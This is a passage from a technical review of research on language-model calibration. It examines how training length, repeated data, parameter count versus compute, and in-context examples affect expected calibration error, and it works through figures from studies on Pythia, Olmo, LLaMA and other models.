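ECE on MMLU rose at step 143,000. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, meaning the model had begun to fit its training text more closely while predicting new text less well. They leave this as a hypothesis because Pythia has no later checkpoints.

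They call 1,000 steps "1 epoch", but an epoch normally means one complete pass through the training data. By Biderman and colleagues' figures, 1,000 steps cover 2.1 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of an epoch. The full run therefore covers about 90% of one epoch rather than 143 epochs, so overfitting is less likely than their terminology suggests.

A standard Pythia model therefore never starts a second pass, although the Pile does contain some duplicated text. Biderman and colleagues also trained versions of the models on a deduplicated Pile of 207 billion tokens, for about one and a half passes. They found no evidence that the partial second pass hurt benchmark scores, though those scores don't measure calibration.

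Overfitting would probably also have worsened the model's calibration on new ordinary text, but ECE stayed low there. A small change in how the model handles answer letters could explain the MMLU result just as well. For an overconfident model with 26% accuracy, a rise in average confidence from 0.30 to 0.33 would raise ECE from 0.04 to 0.07, without any change in what the model has memorised.

One point isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but Pythia has 14 checkpoints between steps 128,000 and 143,000 that could help. A steady rise across them would indicate a real trend, while an erratic pattern would suggest that the last value was a fluctuation.

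### When more training made calibration worse

*Phases of Uncertainty* (Durai, 2025) reports that calibration declined slightly but consistently. Durai trained GPT-2 models for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using five random seeds. At regular intervals, Durai measured next-token ECE on held-out WikiText-2 text and on AG News, a collection of news articles that the models had not trained on.

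Durai tracked confidence by how far the model's predictions were from uniform:

distance from uniform = ln(vocabulary size) − entropy.

Lower entropy therefore means higher confidence. An automatic procedure divided training into three phases, mainly by finding peaks in this distance. The table gives averages over the five seeds.

| Steps | Entropy (nats) | ECE, WikiText-2 | ECE, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
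| 50 to 1,500 | 1.354 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 1,550 to 2,900 | 1.302 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| 2,950 to 3,000 | 1.296 | 0.006 | 0.040 |

In all five runs, confidence rose from the first phase to the second while calibration worsened. If ECE were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in all five runs about 3% of the time. This agreement across runs is more persuasive than the paper's very small p-values, which come from comparing checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so they aren't independent.

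The increase in calibration error on WikiText-2 is too small to matter in practice. Durai describes it as about 23.4%, but the averages given, 0.0049 and 0.0058, differ by 0.0009, or about 18%. On AG News the rise was 0.007. Durai advises developers not to release checkpoints from the second phase, but the loss was still improving during that phase, so an earlier checkpoint would make worse predictions and be only very slightly better calibrated.

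The experiment also probably doesn't show the early part of pretraining. Durai doesn't give the models' parameter count or say whether they started from random parameters. A model with random parameters would start with an entropy of about 10.8 nats, the maximum for this vocabulary. The average over the first phase was only 1.354 nats, equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely tokens. The models had therefore probably been pretrained already, in which case the experiment shows what happens when a base model continues training on a small collection.

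A log loss of 1.354 nats per token is low even for a fully trained GPT-2, for which Braverman and colleagues measured about 3.2 nats on human text. The 1.354 average may include many tokens that are trivial to predict, such as the padding that makes passages equal in length. These tokens would also bring ECE closer to zero.

The difference from Pythia is most likely due to repeated training data. WikiText-2 has about two million words, roughly as much text as Pythia processes in a single step. Durai doesn't state how many tokens each step covered, but at 8,000 per step the models would have gone through WikiText-2 about ten times.

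*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) explains why repetition could matter. It splits calibration error on new data into two parts:

error on new data = error on training data + the gap between them.

The neural networks in that study, which were trained on labelled examples, were usually well calibrated on their training data throughout training. Calibration error on new data therefore came mainly from the gap between calibration on training data and on new data, and this gap was no larger than the ordinary difference in performance between the two. For example, if repeated passes raise a model's average confidence to 0.60, it may be right 60% of the time on text it has seen. If it is equally confident on new text but right only 55% of the time, its ECE there is at least 0.05. A model that sees most of its text only once is unlikely to develop such a gap.

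Zhu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their study. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA further on small sets of instructions, making it a post-trained model, and its calibration usually worsened with each pass. They suggest that larger and more varied sets would do less harm. Neither study varied the number of passes alone. Training one model on fresh text and an identical one on repeated text would test the explanation directly.

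### Confidence in later checkpoints

More recently, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied much larger training runs in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They tested pretraining checkpoints of three open base models on short factual questions. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA at the first and last checkpoints tested.

| Base model | Training tokens, first to last | Accuracy, first to last |
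|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.59 to 5.93 trillion | 51.9% to 65.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.55 to 5.50 trillion | 62.7% to 77.7% |
| Marin 8B | 2.7 to 12.7 trillion | 65.9% to 76.5% |

Each prompt contained five solved examples. Wang and colleagues found likely answers with beam search, which extends the ten most probable partial answers in parallel. They then grouped answers with the same meaning and added up the probabilities in each group. They used the highest total as the model's confidence and call this measure self-consistency. It resembles the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues estimated from random samples instead of beam search.

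On TriviaQA and on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the average ECE over several checkpoints from the later part of training was between 0.02 and 0.07. Because these figures are averages, they don't directly show whether calibration improved or worsened.

Wang and colleagues fitted a rule for adjusting confidence on earlier checkpoints (for Olmo, those at 10%, 20% and 30% of pretraining) and applied it to later ones (for Olmo, from 40% onwards). After this adjustment, ECE for Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA fell from 0.069 to below 0.02, and ECE was below 0.03 for every model on both sets of questions. The rule would not have worked so well if the relationship between confidence and accuracy had changed much between the earlier and later checkpoints. Calibration on these questions was probably quite stable, even though the models were learning many new facts.

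### Questions that only one checkpoint gets right

Stable calibration doesn't show that a model's confidence in a particular answer rises when it learns the relevant fact. Some questions are easy at every stage of training and others are always hard, so confidence could depend only on difficulty. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by pairing an early checkpoint's confidence values with later checkpoints' answers. These values couldn't reflect anything learned since, yet they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8.

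To remove the effect of question difficulty, Wang and colleagues built contrast sets, which contain only the questions that exactly one of two checkpoints answers correctly. Between 40% and 100% of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B changed from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions and from right to wrong on 226, so the contrast set for those two checkpoints has 753 questions. Confidence based only on a question's difficulty would be the same for both checkpoints, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

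Choosing questions this way makes calibrated confidence look miscalibrated. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and both give their answers 80% confidence.

| Outcome | Probability | In the contrast set? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | No |
| Only the first right | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | Yes |
| Only the second right | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | Yes |
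| Both wrong | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | No |

Each checkpoint is right on half of the contrast set, so a confidence of 0.8 appears to be 30 percentage points too high. Wang and colleagues correct for this selection bias by calculating the chance that the first checkpoint is the right one, given that exactly one of them is. If the two confidences are p₁ and p₂,

corrected p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

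Two confidences of 0.8 are both corrected to 0.5, as they should be. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.9 are corrected to 0.06/0.42 = 0.14 and 0.36/0.42 = 0.86.

The formula treats the two checkpoints as independent, but the later one developed from the earlier one. If almost no training separates them and both assign 80% probability to the same answer, the chance that both are right is close to 0.8, not the 0.64 that the formula gives. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less for contrast sets, where the two checkpoints must have given different answers. They also fitted a more flexible correction to the data and got similar results.

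### How closely confidence follows new knowledge

Wang and colleagues compared the base models' confidence with that of an "oracle", a version of the model post-trained to output a confidence score from 0 to 9. To make the oracle, they trained a small set of added parameters on the same late checkpoints' answers, each labelled right or wrong. The table gives AUROC for the base models and the oracle.

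| Model and questions | Base, all questions | Oracle, all questions | Base, contrast sets | Oracle, contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.855 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.823 | 0.840 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 | 0.898 | 0.808 | 0.827 |
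| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.754 | 0.840 |

The base models' own probabilities do about as well as the oracle on all questions, but worse than the oracle on the contrast sets in every row. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy, the difference is 0.004 on all questions and 0.065 on the contrast set.

The contrast-set scores are also inflated, because later checkpoints are usually the ones that are right. Always trusting the later checkpoint would give an AUROC of 0.735 for Marin 8B on Jeopardy, only slightly below the base model's 0.760. Wang and colleagues removed this advantage by giving equal weight to the questions a model had gained and those it had lost. By that measure, Marin 8B was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong on about 67% of the contrast questions, compared with 73% for the oracle. Guessing would give 50%, and the base models scored between 63% and 68%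 across all six rows, so their confidence responds to changes in what they know, but not reliably.

Some of that success doesn't require new knowledge. Wang and colleagues had an earlier checkpoint assign probabilities to the answers that later checkpoints gave. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy, the earlier checkpoint's probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.806 on the contrast sets, higher than the confidence of the later checkpoints that had produced the answers. A checkpoint can assign the correct answer a higher probability than a particular wrong one even when it would have given some other answer itself. In the other five rows, the later checkpoints' own confidence did better.

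The oracle's advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar kinds of question. When Wang and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA or Jeopardy and tested it on biomedical questions, it lost most of its advantage over a version trained only on earlier checkpoints. Part of what it learned may be which topics a model handles well, rather than a general way to tell which questions the model can answer.

The same technique shows how the information inside a model changes during pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained added parameters on one Olmo 3 7B checkpoint and attached them to another.

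| Trained on checkpoint at | Tested on checkpoint at | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.860 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.870 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.885 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.671 |

Wang and colleagues found that parameters trained on the model 10% of the way through pretraining worked almost as well on the final model as parameters trained on that model, but those trained on the final model worked poorly on the early one. They suggest that signals of correctness that form early tend to last, while later training adds others that the early model lacks. They ran this comparison with only one random seed. The comparison also concerns information that extra training can extract from a model, and that information may not affect the probabilities that the base model gives to its own answers.

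## Do parameters and training data have separate effects?

Parameters and training data probably have separate effects, but researchers have barely tested this. No published study appears to have compared the calibration of large base models trained with equal compute, so most known trends with size could also be trends with compute. Results from very small base models suggest that, for the same compute, a larger model is at least as well calibrated as a smaller one trained on more text. However, repeating the same text many times during training can make a model overconfident.

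### Why a size trend is also a compute trend

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so compute rose in proportion to size. Training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations for the 70-million-parameter model, 2.5 × 10²¹ for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2.1 × 10²² for the 12-billion-parameter model.

The lower ECE that Zhu and colleagues found on MMLU in larger Pythia models could have come from the extra parameters or the extra compute. The same uncertainty applies to Kadavath and colleagues' four models.

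Suppose ECE depended only on compute and halved with every tenfold increase. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, one with ten times the parameters would have half the ECE. Training the smaller model on ten times as much text would also halve its ECE, so the first comparison wouldn't show that parameters were the cause. Whether parameters and data have separate effects matters to a developer with a fixed budget, who has to choose between a small model trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on less.

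### A test that public checkpoints allow

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared the log loss of models of several sizes trained with the same compute budget. Each model trained on just enough tokens to use up the budget, so larger models got less text. The size with the lowest loss was the best use of that budget.

Pythia's checkpoints allow a similar test of calibration without new training. The 12-billion-parameter model has about 8.4 times as many parameters as the 1.4-billion-parameter one, so it uses as much compute in about 17,000 steps (143,000/8.4) as the smaller model uses in its full 143,000. The checkpoints in this table each took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations to train.

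| Pythia model | Step | Tokens read | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 143,000 (final) | 300 billion | 212 |
| 2.8B | 73,000 | 153 billion | 55 |
| 6.9B | 29,000 | 61 billion | 9 |
| 12B | 17,000 | 36 billion | 3 |

If all four models had the same ECE, compute alone could explain the trend with size. A lower ECE in the 12-billion-parameter model would mean that, at this compute budget, its extra parameters improved calibration more than additional training text would have. A higher ECE would mean that the additional text would have helped more.

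The comparison is flawed because developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, towards the end of a run. The finished 1.4-billion-parameter model has benefited from this, but the 12-billion-parameter model at step 17,000 has not. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out this problem for Pythia's intermediate checkpoints in general, and *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), a particle physics study that built equal-compute curves from unfinished runs, gives the same warning. Comparing step 33,000 of the smaller model with step 4,000 of the larger one would reduce the problem, since neither run would be near its end.

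Two Olmo 3 models provide another pair with similar training compute. The finished 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached that total roughly a quarter of the way through pretraining. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues already have the larger model's confidence on trivia questions at 20% and 30% of pretraining, on either side of that point, but they reported ECE only as an average over later checkpoints.

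### Equal-compute models, tested on other things

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 base models using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations each, with 85 models on each of three text collections. They trained each model separately, which largely avoids the problem with unfinished runs. They studied whether gaps in log loss between kinds of text close as compute grows, but didn't measure whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

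Held and colleagues found that parameters and data can have different effects. They tested models on written English from different countries, first varying model size with the number of training tokens fixed, then varying tokens with the size fixed at 40 million parameters. Larger models improved more on some countries' English than on others'. More tokens improved every variety by about the same proportion, so the gaps hardly changed. Calibration may or may not follow this pattern, but anyone could check because the models are public.

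These models may be too weak for multiple-choice questions to be a good test, since even the largest training budget is slightly below that of the fully trained 70-million-parameter Pythia. Letter answers were also noisy. When Held and colleagues scored the letter alone, scale explained only 28% of the variation in MMLU loss, compared with 61% when they scored the letter together with the option's text. It would be more practical to start with next-token prediction.

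### The closest evidence on calibration

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published figures that come close to an equal-compute test, although they didn't use them for one. They trained base models with 0.79 million to 170 million parameters to predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Each training length ended with its own reduction in learning rate.

They tested for calibration error by correcting each model's probabilities and measuring how much this reduced log loss, as they did for public models such as Pythia. Here the correction was a small trained network that took only those probabilities as input, which is more flexible than a fixed rule for the top token. The reduction in log loss is a minimum estimate of the calibration error.

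The table pairs models that used similar amounts of compute. Savings are in thousandths of a bit per byte, and lower is better.

| Smaller model | Saving | Larger model | Saving | Larger model's compute relative to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7M, 0.75 billion bytes | 4.38 | 6.3M, 0.31 billion bytes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6.3M, 1.26 billion bytes | 0.83 | 21M, 0.53 billion bytes | 0.64 | 1.42 |
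| 21M, 4.25 billion bytes | 0.58 | 50M, 1.26 billion bytes | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 50M, 10.1 billion bytes | 0.38 | 170M, 4.25 billion bytes | 0.38 | 1.42 |

The larger model is never worse, despite training on less than half as much text. The most striking row is the least reliable, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left the 2.7-million-parameter size out of their own scaling fits after it trained abnormally. The third row isn't reliable either, because with half as much text, the 21-million-parameter model's saving was 0.20, almost the same as the larger model's.

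In two comparisons between models trained on the same amount of text, the larger model had the smaller saving. At 1.26 billion bytes, the saving was 0.83 for the 6.3-million-parameter model and 0.18 for the 50-million-parameter model. At 4.25 billion bytes, it was 0.58 for the 21-million-parameter model and 0.38 for the 170-million-parameter model. Training a model of fixed size on eight times as much text had a less consistent effect. The saving fell from 8.68 to 7.17 for the smallest model and from 1.42 to 0.83 at 6.3 million parameters, but it rose from 0.18 to 0.38 at 50 million.

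Adding parameters seems to improve calibration more than adding training text when models are tiny. Above about 20 million parameters, the differences are no larger than the fluctuations from one training length to the next. The measured calibration errors are also very small, less than 1% of the log loss that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a better model could still remove.

A similar correction on the much larger Pythia models lowered the loss by 0.00198 bits per byte at 14 million parameters, 0.00050 at 1 billion and 0.00057 at 12 billion. This suggests that, with the number of training tokens fixed, calibration stopped improving with size (or with the compute that comes with it) by about 1 billion parameters, at least on ordinary text.

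The choice of training text can matter as well as the amount. The DataDecide base models share a design but were trained on different texts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on either C4, which is cleaned web text, or Dolma, which adds books, code and other sources. The correction saved only 50% to 60% as much for the Dolma models as for the C4 models. Models of the same size were trained for the same number of steps, so neither parameters nor compute explains the difference. This is surprising because the test text was web pages cleaned in much the same way as C4.

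### Small models trained for a very long time

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a next-token ECE between 0.004 and 0.016 for all ten Pythia sizes they tested, on web text from 2026. The smallest Pythia model was trained on about 21,000 tokens for each of its 14 million parameters, and the largest on about 25 per parameter. The low ECE of even the smallest models suggests that very long training on fresh text does not spoil calibration.

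*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports next-token ECE between 0.004 and 0.006 for base models of seven sizes, probably trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Both sets of models are close to calibrated, but the two studies used different texts and bins, so the slightly lower figures here don't show that shorter training improves calibration.

The same paper tested longer training directly, on models with 198 million parameters. These models learned to copy the next-token probabilities of a larger model, called the teacher, so they are not strictly base models. When the researchers extended training from about 4 billion tokens to at least 128 billion, ECE fell for every size of teacher.

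Other copies learned only the teacher's top choice at each position, and longer training made their ECE worse. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, a model trained on the full probabilities learns to give "Paris" 0.6, but for a model trained on the top choice, the target is always "Paris", so the probability it gives "Paris" moves towards 1. Longer training brings a model closer to its training target. Ordinary text is a good target for calibration because if "Paris" follows a kind of context 60% of the time, it is the target in 60% of those cases.

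None of these results covers factual recall or multiple-choice questions, on which small models do worse. For those tasks, the evidence on longer training comes mainly from checkpoints of single runs, where compute rises with the number of tokens.

### When the text repeats

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a few passes over the same text made an insignificant difference to log loss on held-out text. With many passes, held-out loss starts to rise even though training loss keeps falling.

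How soon this happens depends on the model and the text. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026), models pretrained on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text reached their lowest held-out loss after about 9 to 14 passes over the data, with larger models reaching it in fewer passes. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), held-out loss was lowest after 16 of 100 passes.

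Held-out loss can rise steeply when a model is trained repeatedly on the same data. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained a 336-million-parameter model on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. The model's held-out loss rose from 4.89 nats per token after about five passes to 7.61 after 32.

Overconfidence alone can produce a rise like this. Suppose a model chooses between two possible next words and is right 60% of the time. With a confidence of 0.6, its log loss is

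−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 nats.

If its confidence goes up to 0.95 but it is still right 60% of the time, the loss becomes

−0.6 ln 0.95 − 0.4 ln 0.05 = 1.23 nats.

The model's predictions are exactly as informative as before, and the whole increase of 0.56 nats is calibration error. But held-out loss can also rise because a model has replaced useful general patterns with details of its training text, so a rise doesn't prove overconfidence.

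Correcting a network's confidence is one way to separate the two causes. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020) did this by fitting a single temperature on held-out data, which adjusts the confidence of all predictions by one fixed rule. This stopped held-out loss from rising even when the network was far larger than its training set, which suggests that most of the damage came from overconfidence. Nobody seems to have published this check for a language model pretrained on repeated text.

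*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) provides some indirect support. It found that performance usually doesn't decline until long after held-out loss starts to rise. But its models generate text by a different method from the base models described here, and its loss curves don't measure confidence.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring the effect in a language model, but they used a post-trained one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, they trained it to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The last stage of training went through the same 4,000 examples one, three or five times. They then measured ECE on materials added to the database later.

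They also varied the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once in the training set. ECE barely changed with that share after one pass over the data, but rose with it after three or five. Perhaps the model memorised those examples and became overconfident on new combinations, whereas several different materials made from the same elements would have taught it something more general. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, and a set of 4,000 examples is very different from a pretraining collection.

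*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that extra passes over worked solutions raised held-out loss and lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning the model became more confident. Its accuracy on reasoning tasks still rose, so final answers can improve even when confidence in individual tokens becomes less reliable. This result also comes from post-training.

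*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) separated the effects of data quantity and training length in image models. The study varied the number of pretraining images while keeping the number of steps fixed, then did the reverse. It tested every model after further training on the same standard set of photographs. The number of images had little consistent effect on calibration error. Longer pretraining slightly raised calibration error but reduced the number of wrong answers.

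If repeating training text does make base models overconfident, the effect of size will depend on how much text is available. Larger models start to overfit a small collection after fewer passes, so they could be worse calibrated than smaller models after the same number of passes. With enough fresh text, evidence from tiny models suggests that larger models are better calibrated.

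## Do examples in the prompt improve calibration?

Solved examples clearly improve calibration when a base model judges its own answers, but they can make it better or worse when the model answers questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that five examples improved calibration on question answering. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, found that a single example usually made it worse and that further examples only partly reversed this. Accuracy rose in nearly all of these cases, so a higher calibration error doesn't mean the examples did harm overall.

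### Five examples for BIG-bench, twenty for P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues compared zero-shot and 5-shot prompts on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, with lettered options. Their base models were already well calibrated without examples and became better calibrated with five. They plotted this result without giving values, so the size of the gain is unclear. They tested nothing between zero and five examples, so they would have missed a temporary rise in calibration error after the first one or two.

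The examples were a random sample from the same BIG-bench task as the question. Many of these tasks are unusual, so five examples could show the model both what the task was and how to format an answer.

The effect was larger for P(True), whose calibration went from poor to reasonably good with twenty examples from the same task. Kadavath and colleagues' "zero-shot" prompt still contained six fixed examples of mixed types, three labelled true and three false. The improvement therefore came from replacing six general examples with twenty from the same task, so it could be due to the number of examples, their relevance, or both.

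More examples mainly improved the calibration of P(True) and had less effect on AUROC. For example, suppose a model gives a P(True) of 0.55 to every right answer and 0.45 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.45. If examples move these values to 0.95 and 0.05, ECE falls to 0.05 and AUROC stays at 1.

Examples from the task may also show a model how often answers are right. If a model solves 20% of a set of problems, a P(True) of 0.5 on every answer is 30 percentage points too high. Twenty labelled answers, four of them true, would suggest a value near 0.2. Kadavath and colleagues didn't test this. A test would need to change the share of true examples while keeping the task the same.

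On programs and mathematical word problems, however, the answers that a model rated above 50% were right more often with the six fixed examples than with twenty from the task. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the length of the answers in these tasks may explain this.

### A rise after the first example

Zhang and colleagues tested the base models LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 examples. They used the probability of the answer token to measure confidence, calculated ECE with ten bins, and averaged the results over ten runs with different examples. The table shows the results for the 30B model. The first four datasets are for text classification, and the last four contain questions that need some reasoning.

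| Dataset | ECE, 0 examples | ECE, 1 | ECE, 4 | ECE, 8 | Accuracy, 0 examples | Accuracy, 1 | Accuracy, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic of an article) | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 37.0% | 83.0% | 82.1% |
| RTE (does a claim follow from a text?) | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 67.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| CB (true, false or neither) | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.181 | 50.0% | 69.6% | 81.4% |
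| SST-2 (mood of a film review) | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 60.7% | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| StrategyQA | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 45.0% | 61.9% | 67.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.283 | 0.289 | 35.6% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| World Tree | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.206 | not reported | 53.4% | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 38.6% | 56.1% | 64.8% |

Adding one example to the prompt raised accuracy on all eight datasets, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) on six. Zhang and colleagues describe calibration as first worsening and then improving as examples are added, but with four examples, ECE was still above its zero-shot value on the same six datasets.

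Much of the good zero-shot calibration came from models whose accuracy was close to chance. Without examples, LLaMA 7B classified 48.3% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, when guessing would give about 50%, and had an ECE of only 0.038. With eight examples, its accuracy was 95.4% and its ECE was 0.064. Its Brier score would have been close to 0.25 without examples and at most about 0.11 with eight, so a user would prefer the predictions made with examples despite their higher ECE.

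The extra error can be underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so in any bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. With one example, LLaMA 30B got 7% of the SST-2 reviews wrong, so overconfidence accounts for at most 0.07 of its ECE of 0.163, and underconfidence for at least 0.093. The example raised the model's accuracy from 61% to 93%, but its confidence didn't rise as much.

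The models were overconfident on the four reasoning datasets, but this may be due to the written explanations in the examples rather than the number of examples. Each example explained its answer before giving it, so adding the first example also prompted the model to write an explanation before answering. Once a model has written an explanation that points to option C, it will probably give C a high probability whether or not the explanation is sound.

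This also explains how Nakkiran and colleagues could find base models underconfident after reasoning. Suppose half of a model's explanations lead to A and half to B, and after each one the model gives the matching letter a probability of 0.95. Its confidence is 0.95 when measured by the letter's probability, but 0.5 when measured by the share of sampled answers that give the same letter.

Some of the figures are also uncertain. The zero-shot accuracies on CB are all multiples of 1/56, which suggests the test had only 56 questions. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated model with widely spread confidence would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. For SST-2, a second table in the paper's appendix gives an ECE of 0.106 with no examples, 0.339 with one and 0.287 with eight. ECE rises after the first example in both tables, but it falls much less by the eighth in the appendix table.

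### Little help from model size

Adding the first example to the prompt raised ECE on all eight datasets for LLaMA 7B, on seven for 13B and on six for 30B. With four examples, 30B had a lower ECE than 7B on AG News, RTE, CB and StrategyQA, and a higher one on the other four datasets. The differences between the two models are clearest on StrategyQA (0.242 for 7B and 0.161 for 30B) and OpenBookQA (0.130 for 7B and 0.206 for 30B). Several others are tiny, such as the one on World Tree (0.203 for 7B and 0.206 for 30B).

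Accuracy depended on size much more consistently. With four examples, LLaMA 30B was more accurate than LLaMA 7B on every dataset.

### Why adjusting the temperature wasn't enough

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for miscalibration, adjusts all of a model's confidences with one fitted temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers them, and one below 1 raises them. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the base model LLaMA-2 7B, using labelled training data to fit either one temperature without any examples in the prompt, one for each number of examples, or one for each individual prompt. None of the three methods gave satisfactory calibration.

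The next method tested, scaling-binning, also adjusts the confidences, but then sorts them into bins and replaces each one with the average in its bin. The table compares the two methods on prompts with one example, with each method fitted separately to each prompt.

| Dataset | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
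| CB | 0.316 | 0.217 | 0.088 |
| RTE | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| AG News | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.019 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest only that learning from a prompt may have different properties from ordinary supervised training. A more specific explanation is that temperature scaling can't correct overconfidence and underconfidence at the same time. Suppose a model's "Positive" answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 75% of the time, while its "Negative" answers have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 95% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers 0.9 to 0.75, which matches the accuracy of the "Positive" answers, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.55, which makes the underconfidence worse. A model that prefers one label could easily make both kinds of error.

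Scaling-binning reduces ECE, but it gives every answer in a bin the same confidence, which can remove information about which answers are more likely to be right. The paper reports only ECE for the corrected probabilities, so its results don't show whether this happened.

Temperature scaling worked much better in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026). Dhar and colleagues fitted a temperature using only the examples already in the prompt, by comparing the model's prediction for each example with its label. This reduced the average ECE of Phi-4-mini, a post-trained model, from 0.257 to 0.091 over eight datasets. They describe current models as generally overconfident, and a single temperature is well suited to errors that all go in one direction. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the failure on LLaMA-2, whose errors may have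 been more mixed.

### Evidence from post-trained models

Most other studies of examples and calibration used post-trained models. Their results are a poor guide to base models, because instruction tuning raised ECE by about 13 percentage points on average across the six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared. These studies can still show whether examples help a model that starts out overconfident.

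Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, tested Flan-T5-large, a 783-million-parameter model trained to follow instructions. On seven classification datasets, they compared prompts containing no examples with prompts containing three, averaging three runs with different examples. They conclude that adding examples clearly lowered ECE on only two of the seven datasets.

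Two of the reported ECE values can't be right. On SST-2 without examples, the reported accuracy is 94.7% and the ECE is 0.907, which would require an average confidence near zero. But the reported log loss of 0.147 means that the model typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.86. The ECE for RTE has the same problem. The table shows the results for the other five datasets. F1 measures classification performance, taking into account both missed cases and false alarms.

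| Dataset | F1, no examples | F1, 3 examples | ECE, no examples | ECE, 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLU++ (intent of a bank customer) | 29.2 | 40.1 | 0.231 | 0.129 |
| Hate speech | 37.1 | 40.1 | 0.318 | 0.271 |
| ANLI (does a claim follow from a text?) | 52.3 | 52.2 | 0.356 | 0.351 |
| Manifestos (topic of a political sentence) | 14.5 | 13.0 | 0.432 | 0.476 |
| SST-5 (mood of a review, five levels) | 42.0 | 37.6 | 0.142 | 0.183 |

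Calibration and performance improved or worsened together, and on ANLI neither changed much. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in LLaMA, where accuracy and calibration error rose together. An overconfident model whose confidence changes little would produce this result. If its confidence stays at 0.7 and its accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. However, five datasets and one small model are not enough to establish the pattern.

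Dhar and colleagues tested several models, most of them post-trained, and found that giving more examples made little difference to calibration. Average ECE was 0.190 with 3 to 10 examples and 0.181 with 5 to 15, although accuracy usually rose with more examples. On one dataset about when a model should use a tool, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed level.

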